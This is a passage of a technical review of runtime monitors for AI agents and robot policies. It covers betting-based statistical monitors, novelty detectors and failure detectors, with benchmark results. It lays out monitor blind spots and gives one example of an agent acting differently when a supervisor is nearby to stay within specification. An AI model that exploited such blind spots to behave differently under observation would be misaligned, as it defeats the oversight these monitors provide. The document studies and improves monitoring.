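The scoring-rule monitor cannot detect the wind if the agent chooses left and right equally often. With the wind, moves succeed 95% of the time in one direction and 55% in the other, which averages 75%, as the model predicts. The Brier score is 0.125 for a success and 1.125 for a slip, so its average is 0.375 with or without the wind. The monitor uses the predicted probability of each outcome but not the direction of the move, so running it longer provides no more evidence.

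The allowed range makes the blind spot larger. If the agent moves right between 25% and 75% of the time, the overall success rate stays between 0.65 and 0.85, and this monitor would miss the wind. The monitor in the table can detect the wind only because the agent chooses left 90% of the time, which lowers the overall rate to 0.59.

Henzinger and colleagues also describe a differential monitor, which compares a model's scores with those of a reference model. A reference that included the wind would average 0.295 in the balanced case, clearly better than 0.375. The comparison would expose the error, but only if someone had already thought to include the wind in the reference model.

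### From a guess to a fair bet

Kurečka and colleagues compare two ways to turn the monitor's current estimate of the true probabilities into a fair bet. Both start by giving each outcome x a positive weight w(x) that measures how strongly the monitor favours x.

The scale construction divides all the weights by the highest average weight that any allowed distribution p can produce:

payoff(x) = w(x) / maxₚ Σᵧ p(y) · w(y).

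The other construction uses the reverse information projection (RIPr). It rescales the weights into a probability distribution q and finds the allowed distribution p\* that minimizes the divergence KL(q‖p\*). The bet's payoff is then q(x)/p\*(x). The best bet in the wind example has this form.

The difference matters most when the guess lies inside the allowed range. Suppose the monitor correctly estimates that moves to the right succeed 80% of the time. The nearest allowed distribution is then the estimate itself, so the RIPr bet pays exactly 1 for either outcome and the wealth does not change. With the scale construction, the monitor might start with the best bet against the middle of the range, which pays 0.80/0.75 for a success and 0.20/0.25 for a failure, and shrink both payoffs until the bet is fair. The payoffs are then about 1.04 and 0.78, and the monitor loses about 2% of its wealth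 per move, so its wealth falls by a factor of 100 in about 240 moves. It would have to recover this loss before it could raise an alarm about a deviation elsewhere.

For polytopic models, Kurečka and colleagues prove that for every fair bet, there is a bet of the RIPr form that pays at least as much for every outcome. For interval models, one can compute p\* quickly by dividing q by a suitable constant and moving any value outside its bounds to the nearest bound.

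The paper's own design, the mixture of linear monitors, computes the weights as w(x) = exp(φₓ · θ), where φₓ lists the features of outcome x and θ is a list of parameters shared by all states. Before the run, the program draws 300 random values of θ and gives each an equal share of the starting wealth, so each value acts much like one of the separate gamblers in the earlier tests.

The researchers prove that an idealized version with infinitely many values of θ never falls far behind the best single value θ\*. After T steps, its log wealth is lower by at most

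‖θ\*‖²/(2σ²) + d · ln(1 + 2BTσ) + d/2,

where d is the number of features, B is the largest size of any feature and σ is the spread of the random draws. This grows only with the logarithm of time, so the resulting delay becomes negligible, relative to the total, as the alarm threshold rises. At ordinary thresholds the bound is loose. With two features no larger than 1 and σ = 1, it exceeds 14 after 350 steps, while an alarm at α = 0.05 requires a log wealth of only 3. The case for the method at such thresholds therefore rests on experiments.

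### Results in 23 environments

Kurečka and colleagues tested the monitors in 18 Markov chains from a standard collection of verification problems, such as communication protocols, and five grid worlds with wind. They altered the models of the Markov chains in nine ways, for example by swapping the largest and smallest probabilities in each state, and left the wind out of the grid-world models. Each model came in an exact version and four versions with ranges. Including the unaltered models, there were 925 cases, each with 300 runs of 10,000 steps at α = 0.05.

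The model was unaltered in 90 cases, and in 58 others the true probabilities were still within the allowed set. The false-alarm rate was below 5% in each of these cases.

The researchers measured detection against an "oracle" monitor that knew the true probabilities. It raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. Of these, the mixture of linear monitors with RIPr bets missed 5.0%, the scoring-rule monitor with RIPr bets missed 15.8%, and the transition-wise monitor missed 21.5%. The mixture was faster than the scoring-rule monitor in 35.3% of runs and slower in 11.6%, and the two tied in most of the rest.

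RIPr bets made the scoring-rule monitor faster in 77.2% of runs and slower in 5.0%, but the monitor detected more runs overall with scaled bets. The choice made little difference for the linear monitors, because their weights are flexible enough to come close to the neutral bet with either type.

Coordinates helped even more in the grid worlds, where the two lines now had 100 and 1,250 cells. The mixture with coordinates detected nearly twice as many runs as the version without them, 3.0 times as many as the scoring-rule monitor and 5.6 times as many as the transition-wise one. The test of Sethi and colleagues is optimal in the limit, but it detected none because an agent in a large grid seldom returns to the same cell.

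The comparison favours coordinates, however, because the simulated fault was a wind that always blew in the same direction. Detecting a fault that depended on something else, such as the robot's battery level, would require a different feature. Leaving out the right feature can make a deviation undetectable, but it cannot cause extra false alarms, because every bet is fair whatever the features are.

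Excluding the 58 cases in which the model still allowed the true probabilities, the oracle raised no alarm in about a tenth of the runs with altered models or wind. In those runs, 10,000 steps were too few to detect the deviation, even with exact information about what to look for.

### What wider ranges hide

Sethi and colleagues prove a lower limit on the average delay of any valid test that is certain to detect a deviation eventually:

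E[τ] ≥ log(1/α) / D − c.

Here D is the smallest state-weighted KL divergence between the true behaviour and any allowed model, and c is a constant independent of α. Adding models to the allowed set can reduce D but never increase it, so a wider range can only lengthen the delay. The next table shows the effect for the wind example at α = 0.01, assuming the best possible bets and ignoring overshoot.

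| Allowed success rate | Moves to the right (true rate 0.95) | Moves to the left (true rate 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.75 | 32 | 49 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 49 | 92 |
| 0.65 to 0.85 | 91 | 217 |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 276 | 895 |
| 0.55 to 0.95 | not detectable | not detectable |

The detection delay depends on how far the true rate is from the nearest edge of the range. The inverse-square pattern that Gauthier and colleagues found for small deviations therefore applies to this distance, so a deviation just outside the range can take an extremely long time to detect.

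For the inspection robot, a monitor using the range of 0.84 to 0.96 estimated from 100 junctions could not detect a fall in the slowing rate from 0.9 to 0.85, even though the robot would then go through 50% more junctions without slowing. It would take about 820 junctions to detect a fall to 0.8, compared with 104 for a monitor given the correct rate of 0.9. If the engineers had recorded 1,000 junctions, the range would narrow to about 0.88 to 0.92, and the monitor would detect the fall to 0.8 after about 180 junctions.

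### Testing only what matters

Ranges that reflect a lack of data should shrink as data accumulate, but an operator may also want a range because small changes are harmless. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) treats the second case separately, as a question of whether there is enough evidence of a change beyond a tolerance to justify action. Before monitoring, the operator decides which changes are acceptable and which larger change would justify action. The test then limits false alarms for all acceptable changes.

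Tolerance can also depend on which part of the model is wrong. Henzinger and colleagues describe a weighted monitor that counts some predictions more than others. In their example, a model of a bank's lending is wrong about how many applicants belong to each of two groups and how many borrowers repay, but right about how often each group receives loans. The ordinary monitor detects that the model differs from reality, but a monitor that scores only the lending decisions does not, which is the right result if the model is meant to check that lending is fair.

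In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) go further and monitor only the condition on which a safety proof relies. In one example, a robot moves 0.01 towards its target at each step, but with probability 0.25 it slips back by the same distance instead. It should therefore advance by 0.005 per step on average, which is enough to prove that it will reach the target. The monitor bets that the average progress is smaller. A slip multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1 + 0.75λ and a forward step multiplies it by 1 − 0.25λ, where λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1.

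An alarm in this example means that the proof no longer applies, but the robot may still succeed. If a slope raised the probability of slipping to 0.4, the required condition would no longer hold, but the robot would still move towards its target on average.

Small violations remain hard to detect even with such a narrow test. In a simulated control system, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the controller's input by 5%, which violated the condition at every step. Three versions of the monitor detected the violation in only 19, 12 and 16 of 50 runs. When the input was weakened by 20%, all three detected it in every run.

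### From a model of the environment to a policy

The theory of Kurečka and colleagues also applies to an agent's actions. The monitor then bets on the next action given the situation, instead of on the next state given the current state and action.

Suppose the specification allows the inspection robot to slow down with any probability from 0.85 to 0.95, but the robot does so with probability 0.7. The nearest allowed value is 0.85, so the best bet pays 0.7/0.85 ≈ 0.82 when the robot slows down and 0.3/0.15 = 2 when it does not. The expected payoff is 1 if the robot slows down with probability 0.85 and less than 1 for any higher allowed probability. An alarm takes about 64 junctions at α = 0.01, compared with 30 when the specification is exactly 0.9. The compliance test of Gauthier and colleagues is the special case in which the range is a single value.

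The five grid worlds already contain a step of this kind. The agent chooses a direction at random and the environment then moves it, and these are separate transitions in the Markov chain. A monitor can therefore test the policy by betting on the choice of direction, and test the environment model by betting on the movement.

A range of allowed rates gives an agent more freedom than it gives an environment, because an agent may be able to exploit the range. For example, the robot could slow down 95% of the time when a supervisor is nearby and 85% of the time otherwise. The specification allows both rates after any history, so a monitor would treat this pattern as compliant even if it had a record of where the supervisor was. To rule the pattern out, the designer would have to require that the rate not depend on the supervisor's presence.

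## How do novelty detectors flag unusual behaviour without a written policy?

Even when a specification uses ranges, someone must decide which probabilities to allow in each situation. For many learned agents nobody can do this, because a situation may consist of dozens of sensor values or a camera image. A novelty detector uses recordings of normal runs in place of a specification. Engineers need to know much less about the agent to build one, but an alarm means only that something differs from the recordings.

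### From normal runs to a threshold

To build most novelty detectors, engineers record the agent during normal operation and fit a model to some of the recordings. The model scores each new reading, or short series of readings, higher the less it resembles the normal data. The engineers then score normal runs kept out of the fitting and set the alarm threshold above most of these scores.

A common threshold is the 99th percentile of the held-out scores. However, about 1% of normal readings exceed it, which causes repeated false alarms, as with the artificial pancreas. Engineers can instead set the threshold at the highest score in n held-out runs. A new normal run of the same length and under the same conditions then exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1), since each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score. Keeping that probability to 1% therefore requires 99 held-out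 runs.

### Novelty without deviation, and deviation without novelty

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) describes a monitor that uses training data in place of a written specification. The monitor watches an agent that defends a simulated computer network. It flags any transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) whose probability in the training data is below a chosen threshold.

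The training data come from games against an attacker with a fixed strategy. Suppose this attacker takes over each part of the network in turn, and a new attacker heads straight for the main server. The network will then pass through unfamiliar states, and the monitor should raise an alarm even if the defending agent is following its policy exactly. The alarm is still useful because it is meant to hand unfamiliar attacks over to human experts.

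Novelty can also come from gaps in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle built for European roads. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the conditions the vehicle is meant to handle, while a rare European sign is within them but may be just as new to a model trained on few pictures of it.

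The opposite error occurs when an agent deviates in a familiar way. If the inspection robot starts to slow down at 70% of junctions instead of 90%, each fast pass still looks like the fast passes in its normal recordings. A detector that scores passes one at a time will never flag the change. To catch it, the detector would have to score many passes together, such as by counting the fast ones in each group of ten junctions. With an alarm at five or more, it would detect the deviation after about 67 junctions on average and raise a false alarm about once every 6,100 junctions.

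Detectors that predict the next state from the current state and action can also miss a wrong action that the machine carries out properly, because the prediction is still correct. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that has moved into unfamiliar territory where every transition remains perfectly predictable. Adding a second score for unusual combinations of state and action gave no discernible benefit in their experiments. But they changed only the sensors, the actuators and the environment, not the policy, so they did not test the case in which such a score should matter most.

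### Predicting the next reading

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built an early detector for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). It learns how each sensor value normally depends on earlier ones. To do this, it uses recurrent implicit quantile networks, which keep a memory of earlier readings and learn the whole spread of possible next values, not just the average.

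At each step, five models trained from different starting points each draw eight predictions of the next reading. The score is the average distance between these 40 predictions and the actual reading oₜ:

Aₜ = (1/40) Σᵢ |oₜ − ôₜ⁽ⁱ⁾|,

where ôₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the ith prediction and the distance adds up the differences in all sensor values.

This score mixes novelty with ordinary unpredictability. If the predictions for a value are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a reading of 5 is normal but scores 2.5. If every prediction is exactly 5, a reading of 7 should be impossible but gets a lower score of 2. A likelihood ratio would avoid this problem because it accounts for how probable each reading was.

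Danesh and Fern raise alarms with CUSUM, using a threshold of 0.01 and subtracting an allowance of 0.0018 at each step. Because they sum distances rather than log-likelihood ratios, the earlier guarantee about the average time to a false alarm does not apply.

They tested the detector in seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and walking. For each task they recorded 10,000 normal runs, and 1,000 runs for each of eight changes that began partway through a run. Four changes affected the sensors, through noise, shutdown, wrong calibration or gradual drift. The others were wind from the left or right, different gravity, and altered parts of the agent, such as a weaker engine.

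The standard measure of success is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When predicting one step ahead, the detector had an average AUC of at least 0.97 for sensor faults in six tasks and 0.74 in the seventh. For wind, gravity and altered parts, its average was between 0.78 and 0.87.

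These physical changes also lowered the agent's reward more than sensor faults did. In the landing task, its average reward was 214 in normal conditions, between 124 and 186 with sensor faults, and between 81 and 118 with the physical changes.

The detector's average delay was only three to seven steps, but it also raised alarms on 7% to 17% of normal time steps. In the pole-balancing task, it detected sensor faults after 5.1 steps on average, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. Random alarms at that rate would take 5.9 steps on average, so the short delay is hardly evidence of detection. The result for Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm, is more convincing. The delay was 3.4 steps with a false-alarm rate of 9%, whereas random alarms at that rate would take about 11 steps. Danesh and Fern conclude that practical use would require false-alarm rates orders of magnitude lower.

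Predicting further ahead helped detect gradual drift, which barely changes any single reading. But it made a sensor shutdown harder to detect, because the effect of the sudden change was spread over many predictions.

### A threshold from the model's own predictions

A CUSUM threshold that suits one task may not suit another, and tuning it requires some idea of what faults to expect. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) avoids this tuning by deriving a new threshold at every step from the agent's world model, which predicts what the agent will see next. Some agents already use a world model to plan or learn.

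Their main experiments use a world model called DreamerV2. At each step it forms a compact description z of the scene from its memory of the run, h, and the current image, x. It also predicts z from memory alone. The detector's score is the KL divergence between the two:

surprise = KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ].

This is Bayesian surprise in the usual sense, a change in belief.

For the threshold, the detector empties the memory, written h₀, and computes z twice more, once without the image and once with it:

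threshold = KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀) ] − KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x) ].

The detector raises an alarm when the surprise exceeds a threshold. The threshold is how much closer a description based on the image alone comes to the full description than a prediction made with neither image nor memory.

Suppose z records only whether a door is open. The model gives a probability of 0.9 that it is open when it uses both memory and the image, 0.5 when it uses neither, and 0.8 when it uses the image alone. The threshold is then 0.37 − 0.04 = 0.33. If the agent has just unlocked the door and memory alone gives a probability of 0.85, the surprise is 0.01. But if the agent has not touched the door and memory alone gives 0.2, the surprise is 1.15, which is above the threshold, so the detector raises an alarm.

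The method has nothing to tune, so an operator cannot accept a longer delay in exchange for a lower false-alarm rate. The formula also does not limit the probability of a false alarm, and the evidence that false alarms are rare comes from experiments.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the detector in small grid puzzles, four Atari games and four simulated robots, with 300 runs in each altered environment. Its false-positive rate was at most 1% in the unaltered Atari games, robot tasks and main grid puzzle. Danesh and Fern's detector, which the researchers retuned for each task, had rates of 17% to 43% in the Atari games and 52% in the puzzle.

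The world-model detector was fastest when a change was obvious in the image. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, it detected invisible, recoloured or motionless cars almost immediately. Detecting altered gravity in Seaquest took 46 steps on average. For a four-legged robot with altered damping, it took 90 to 113 steps, and its AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing. Danesh and Fern's detector was often faster in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, but its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%, so many of the early alarms may have been accidental.

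The result also depends on the world model's training data. In one puzzle, the agent had always passed through a door from left to right and had no reason to look back. When the researchers moved its starting point, the detector flagged the back of the door as novel, although the door had not changed. They had meant to test whether the detector would flag that the goal no longer worked. After they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose from 49% to 91%.

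### Looking for patterns over time

Most earlier tests added noise that was independent from one step to the next, but real faults often persist. Dust on a camera lens, for instance, causes similar errors in a whole series of images. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces tests in which the noise becomes correlated over time while its overall level stays the same.

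In the simplest test, the agent receives a single noise value at each step. The values are independent at first, but partway through the run each one starts to depend strongly on the one before it, or on the one two steps earlier.

They compared their own detector with PEDM, a 2023 detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action. PEDM had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.50 on the two versions and failed to raise an alarm within the 200 steps allowed. One would expect this from a detector that learned from independent noise, because its best prediction is always the average value, and the typical distance from the average depends only on the noise level, which did not change.

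The detector DEXTER examines the last ten readings together. For each sensor, it computes a large set of statistics about the window, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. It then scores these statistics with an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that repeatedly split the normal data at random values. An unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest, so it gets a higher score. The final score, Aₜ, is the average over all sensors.

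To raise alarms, the researchers apply CUSUM to the amounts by which the scores exceed their normal average, Ā:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā).

Novelty detectors compute a similar sum over each held-out normal run, record its highest value and choose a threshold that only 1% of these values exceed.

The published algorithm does not quite achieve this target. Its threshold calculation allows the sum to fall below zero, but the live detector resets negative sums to zero and so reaches high values more often. If normal scores vary randomly around their average, the false-alarm rate should be about 2% of runs instead of 1%. The threshold also suits only runs of the original length. In a normal run four times as long, the chance of a false alarm would be about 40%, because the sum does not tend to fall while the agent behaves normally. Subtracting a small allowance at each step, as Danesh and Fern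 do, would reduce this problem.

On the simplest test, DEXTER had AUCs of 0.89 and 0.83 and raised an alarm after 20 and 28 steps. When the researchers added the same kinds of noise to the sensors of a simulated cart with a balancing pole, DEXTER took 13 to 23 steps to raise an alarm, while PEDM took 79 to 199. But when the noise disturbed the movement of a simulated robot arm itself, DEXTER's AUC was only 0.51 to 0.70.

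PEDM was much better at detecting severe, sudden changes to the cart, such as a strong outside force. It usually raised an alarm within three steps, while DEXTER took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

### What do the benchmarks test?

In a benchmark, a fault that makes the agent fail at once is too easy to detect, so Danesh and Fern left out changes that would soon make the agent fall or crash. By contrast, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) mainly wanted to study how agents adapt, so in *NovPhy*, a set of tasks in the video game Angry Birds, they changed the game so that the usual solution no longer works. They note that this makes detection trivial, since an agent only has to check whether its usual solution still succeeds.

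Sensor noise can be almost as easy to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on nine anomalies in a simulated lunar landing. Each run lasted up to 500 steps and the anomaly began a third of the way through, so the longest possible detection delay was 334 steps. The table shows the detector with the highest AUC for each anomaly.

| Anomaly | Where the researchers introduced it | Best AUC | Average delay of that detector, in steps |
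|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all sensors | Recording | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Recording | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Recording | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | Recording | 0.997 | 0 |
| Readings that arrive late | Recording | 0.697 | 323 |
| Engine control that sticks | Live run | 0.919 | 45 |
| All movements too large | Live run | 0.927 | 297 |
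| Movements that gradually become too large | Live run | 0.869 | 326 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | Live run | 0.636 | 334 |

For the first five anomalies, the researchers altered the recording after the run. The agent never received the false readings, so they did not affect its landing. Near-perfect scores on these tests therefore show only that a detector can recognize a corrupted recording, not changed behaviour. Late readings are harder to detect because each one is a normal state that the lander passed through a few steps earlier.

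The live faults change the agent's path but not its policy. The same is true of the tests by Danesh and Fern, Zollicoffer and colleagues, and Nasvytis and colleagues. All of them put a trained agent in altered conditions. The closest test of deviation from a specified policy would replace the agent's policy and keep the conditions unchanged, but none of them does this.

The way researchers compute the AUC can also inflate it. Some detectors' scores rise towards the end of every run, even a normal one. If researchers compare readings after the fault with earlier ones from the same run, this rise looks like detection. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each reading with one from the same step of a fault-free run. With the usual comparison, a detector based on how quickly similar paths diverge had an average AUC of 0.90, and it scored 0.81 even on runs with no fault. With the new comparison,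 its average AUC fell to 0.54. Danesh and Fern, and Nasvytis and colleagues, compare readings within runs, so their results may include some of this effect.

### How well do current detectors work?

A detector with a high AUC can still raise an alarm late. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM had the highest average AUC, 0.87, but took 272 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score in held-out normal data, and most abnormal readings did not reach that score until late in the run. A detector that used statistics of recent readings had a slightly lower AUC, 0.84, but took 49 steps.

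The same researchers later compared fifteen detectors in six environments, including simulated walking robots and a simple video game. With the older comparison, eight detectors appeared to find anomalies in entirely normal runs. With the stricter one, the researchers' own detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUC, 0.958.

ACTI predicts each state from the previous one, and also predicts the previous state from the current one. It compares how well the two predictions fit, measures how unusual the result is for that step of a run, and averages this measure over the last 20 steps. The backward prediction turned out to be unnecessary, since a version without it had a similar AUC and a shorter delay. Mittag and colleagues recommend using that version. Averaging over time helped most, raising the AUC by 0.04 at medium severity.

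False alarms remain a problem even for ACTI. When its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of abnormal readings, it also flags about 13% of normal ones. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more abnormal readings or take longer to raise an alarm.

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics for each sensor with two: the average of the recent readings and a measure of how similar the latest reading is to the others. It was about five percentage points more accurate on average than strong competitors and needed about one six-hundredth of the computation.

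Aljaafari and colleagues take this as a sign that many kinds of anomaly leave similar traces. It may also mean that the benchmarks contain mostly simple anomalies. An agent that swapped its action probabilities between odd and even steps, as in an earlier example, would leave both statistics unchanged over a long run.

### Does detection make an agent safer?

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes early enough for intervention. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. In normal conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. They then changed the box in five ways and recorded another 100 runs for each change. They counted a run as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or fell onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

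Researchers compared PEDM with two other detectors, one that looks for the most similar state in the training data and one that predicts several steps ahead. All three did well on the usual measure, AUC, averaging 0.89 or 0.90. The researchers set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on held-out normal data.

To find out how early an alarm had to come, the researchers replayed each dangerous run and stopped the arm at earlier and earlier steps until the box no longer fell. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the fall, depending on the change. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came before the last step at which stopping would have prevented the fall. The table shows the results for PEDM.

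| Change | Dangerous runs out of 100 | Falls that stopping the arm could prevent | AUC | Timely alarms in dangerous runs | Alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
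| Box that moves | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

On average, the three detectors raised timely alarms in 52% to 65% of dangerous runs and alarms in 81% to 85% of harmless ones. Some harmful changes are hard to detect early. The arm's sensors report positions and movements but not weight, so the heavy box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it.

Most alarms in harmless runs correctly report novelty, because the box has changed, and are false only as warnings of danger. When the box was near the edge of the table, PEDM gave a timely alarm in 9 of the 12 dangerous runs but also raised alarms in about 46 of the 88 harmless ones. An operator who stopped the arm at every alarm would prevent most falls but interrupt many runs that would have ended safely. Haider and colleagues conclude that such detectors are sensitive but not specific, and that deciding which novel situations are dangerous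 requires further knowledge of the task.

The benefit also depends on what happens after the alarm. With the moving box, PEDM had an AUC of 0.98 but gave timely alarms in only 29% of dangerous runs. Even a perfect detector would have reached just 40%, because stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 falls. To prevent the rest, the arm would need a better response than stopping.

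## How are learned robot policies watched for failure?

Many robots now learn by imitation. People demonstrate a task, often a few dozen times, and a neural network, called the policy, learns to produce similar movements from camera images and joint positions. No separate specification gives the right action for each situation, so monitors look for signs that the task will fail. They compare the policy's latest plan with its earlier ones, or the current run with recorded successes. Checking the robot's actions against the policy's own probabilities would not reveal a failure, because the robot always draws its actions from those probabilities, even when it is about to drop an object.

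### Comparing successive plans

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) describe Sentinel, a monitor they built for diffusion policies. These policies produce a movement plan by refining random numbers in many small steps. Sampling plans from such a policy is easy, but computing the probability of any one plan is hard, so the likelihood ratios from earlier sections are not readily available.

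In their experiments the policy plans 16 actions, carries out the first 4 or 8, and then plans again. Successive plans therefore overlap by 12 or 8 actions. Sentinel's consistency check, called STAC, draws between 32 and 256 sample plans each time and measures how much the new plans differ from the old ones over the shared period. One of its measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

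Here x and x′ are old plans, y and y′ are new ones, and k is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical plans and approaches 0 for very different ones. STAC adds up D from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and plans count as identical if they pass on the same side and as having no similarity if they pass on opposite sides. If the share of plans that go left changes from p to q, the difference between the two sets of plans is D = 2(p − q)². A robot whose plans are evenly split and then all go left adds 0.5 to its total. This also happens in successful runs, so the threshold allows for it. A robot that keeps switching all its plans from one side to the other adds 2 each time, so its total soon becomes unusually high. But if every plan leads to the same wrong place, the total stays at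 zero because each new plan agrees with the last.

### Adding a check on progress

This blind spot showed up in a simulated task called Cover Object, in which two robots must drape a cloth over a box. When Agia and colleagues moved the box to positions outside the training data, the robots usually let go of the cloth too early, and did so consistently. STAC detected only 12% of the failures.

Sentinel therefore also sends camera images, about one per second, to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. The model must write questions about the robot's motion, answer them, and then classify the run as "ok" or "failure". The researchers queried the model twice per run. Sentinel raises an alarm if either the vision-language model or its other check flags a failure.

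The next table gives the share of failures detected, followed by the share of successful runs with a false alarm. In Close Box, two simulated robots fold down the lids of a box. This task appears twice because the researchers tested it under changes that caused different kinds of failure.

| Task | Typical failure | STAC | Vision-language model | Sentinel (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box | Erratic movement | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 13% |
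| Close Box | Lack of progress | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |
| Cover Object | Lack of progress | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 88%, 11% |
| Push Chair (real robot) | Chair turns aside | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 100%, 10% |

The Push Chair figures come from only ten failures and ten successes. A monitor that detects 75% of failures in the long run would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

STAC also raised alarms sooner than the vision-language model. For erratic failures with unfamiliar box sizes, STAC took 14.7 seconds on average and the model took 21.0, in a task limited to 24 seconds. In Cover Object, the model's alarms came about 12 seconds into a 13-second task, which left little time to intervene. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they expect a lack of progress to be less urgent than a collision.

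The choice of model mattered a great deal. GPT-4o worked well on Close Box but raised false alarms in 95% of successful Cover Object runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite problem, so the researchers used it only for Cover Object, with a majority vote over three prompts. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be more reliable, but an operator would still have to test them on any new task.

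Results on the Close Box task are further evidence that novelty alone is a poor sign of failure. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs with unfamiliar box sizes. Three novelty detectors that compared camera observations with those from normal runs flagged all of these successful runs, while STAC flagged 7%.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Agia and colleagues set STAC's threshold by conformal prediction, which limits false alarms without any assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution. It generalizes the rule from the previous section, where the threshold was the highest score in n held-out runs. If the researchers record M successful runs and set the threshold at the kth lowest final total, the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run from the same source is at most

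(M + 1 − k) / (M + 1).

M was 50 for the simulated tasks, so a threshold at the second-highest total gives a limit of 2/51, or about 3.9%. The limit covers the whole run because STAC's total never falls, so a run that crosses the threshold at any moment is still above it at the end.

Small calibration sets weaken the guarantee. Push Chair had ten calibration runs, so even a threshold at the highest total would only limit false alarms to 1 in 11. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 runs. The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. With 50 runs and a threshold at the second-highest total, about 28% of such sets would give an actual false-alarm rate above 5%.

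The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new run with a calibration run would not change the probabilities. New lighting, new objects, a new task or poorly chosen calibration data can break this assumption. When Agia and colleagues calibrated STAC on the training demonstrations instead of the robot's own runs, false alarms rose significantly, because small errors took the robot into states that the demonstrations did not contain.

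The procedure does not limit missed alarms, because the calibration set contains no failures. If the score were a random number unrelated to the robot, the guarantee would still hold, but the monitor would detect only about 4% of failures. Showing that a score detects failures requires experiments that include failures.

The guarantee also doesn't cover Sentinel's vision-language model, which has no calibrated threshold. Even if each check raised false alarms in only 5% of successful runs, the two together could raise them in up to 10%.

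### Learning from successful runs alone

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, which uses novelty detection to watch for failures. They compare several scores, and their own, logpZO, was the most consistent. It uses a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into standard Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the network's output vector, and unfamiliar observations tend to produce vectors longer than typical noise.

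The alarm threshold changes over the course of a run. Some of the calibration runs are used to find the average score at each moment, and the rest to find how far a successful run normally strays from that average. The threshold is the average plus a margin, chosen so that about 95% of successful runs stay below the threshold throughout.

A threshold based on the total for an entire run, like STAC's, can delay alarms. Suppose a normal run adds 0.1 per step for 100 steps and the threshold is 12. If a robot is twice as erratic from the start, its total after 20 steps will be 4 instead of 2, but it won't reach 12 until step 60. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 steps on average, while STAC's average detection time was 352. A time-varying threshold reduced this to 119 and improved 13 of 16 results across the simulated tasks, though accuracy fell in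 a can-moving task. Xu and colleagues ran these tests on STAC without Sentinel's vision-language model.

STAC was also slow to compute. Drawing its 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per step, while logpZO took 0.04 seconds, so STAC was left out of the tests on a real robot, in which two arms folded a towel or wiped up a spill.

The best score in each setting averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that set off no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. If 5% of successes set off a false alarm, 76% would mean detecting 57% of failures. Because the best score was picked separately for each setting, any single score chosen beforehand would do no better on average and probably somewhat worse.

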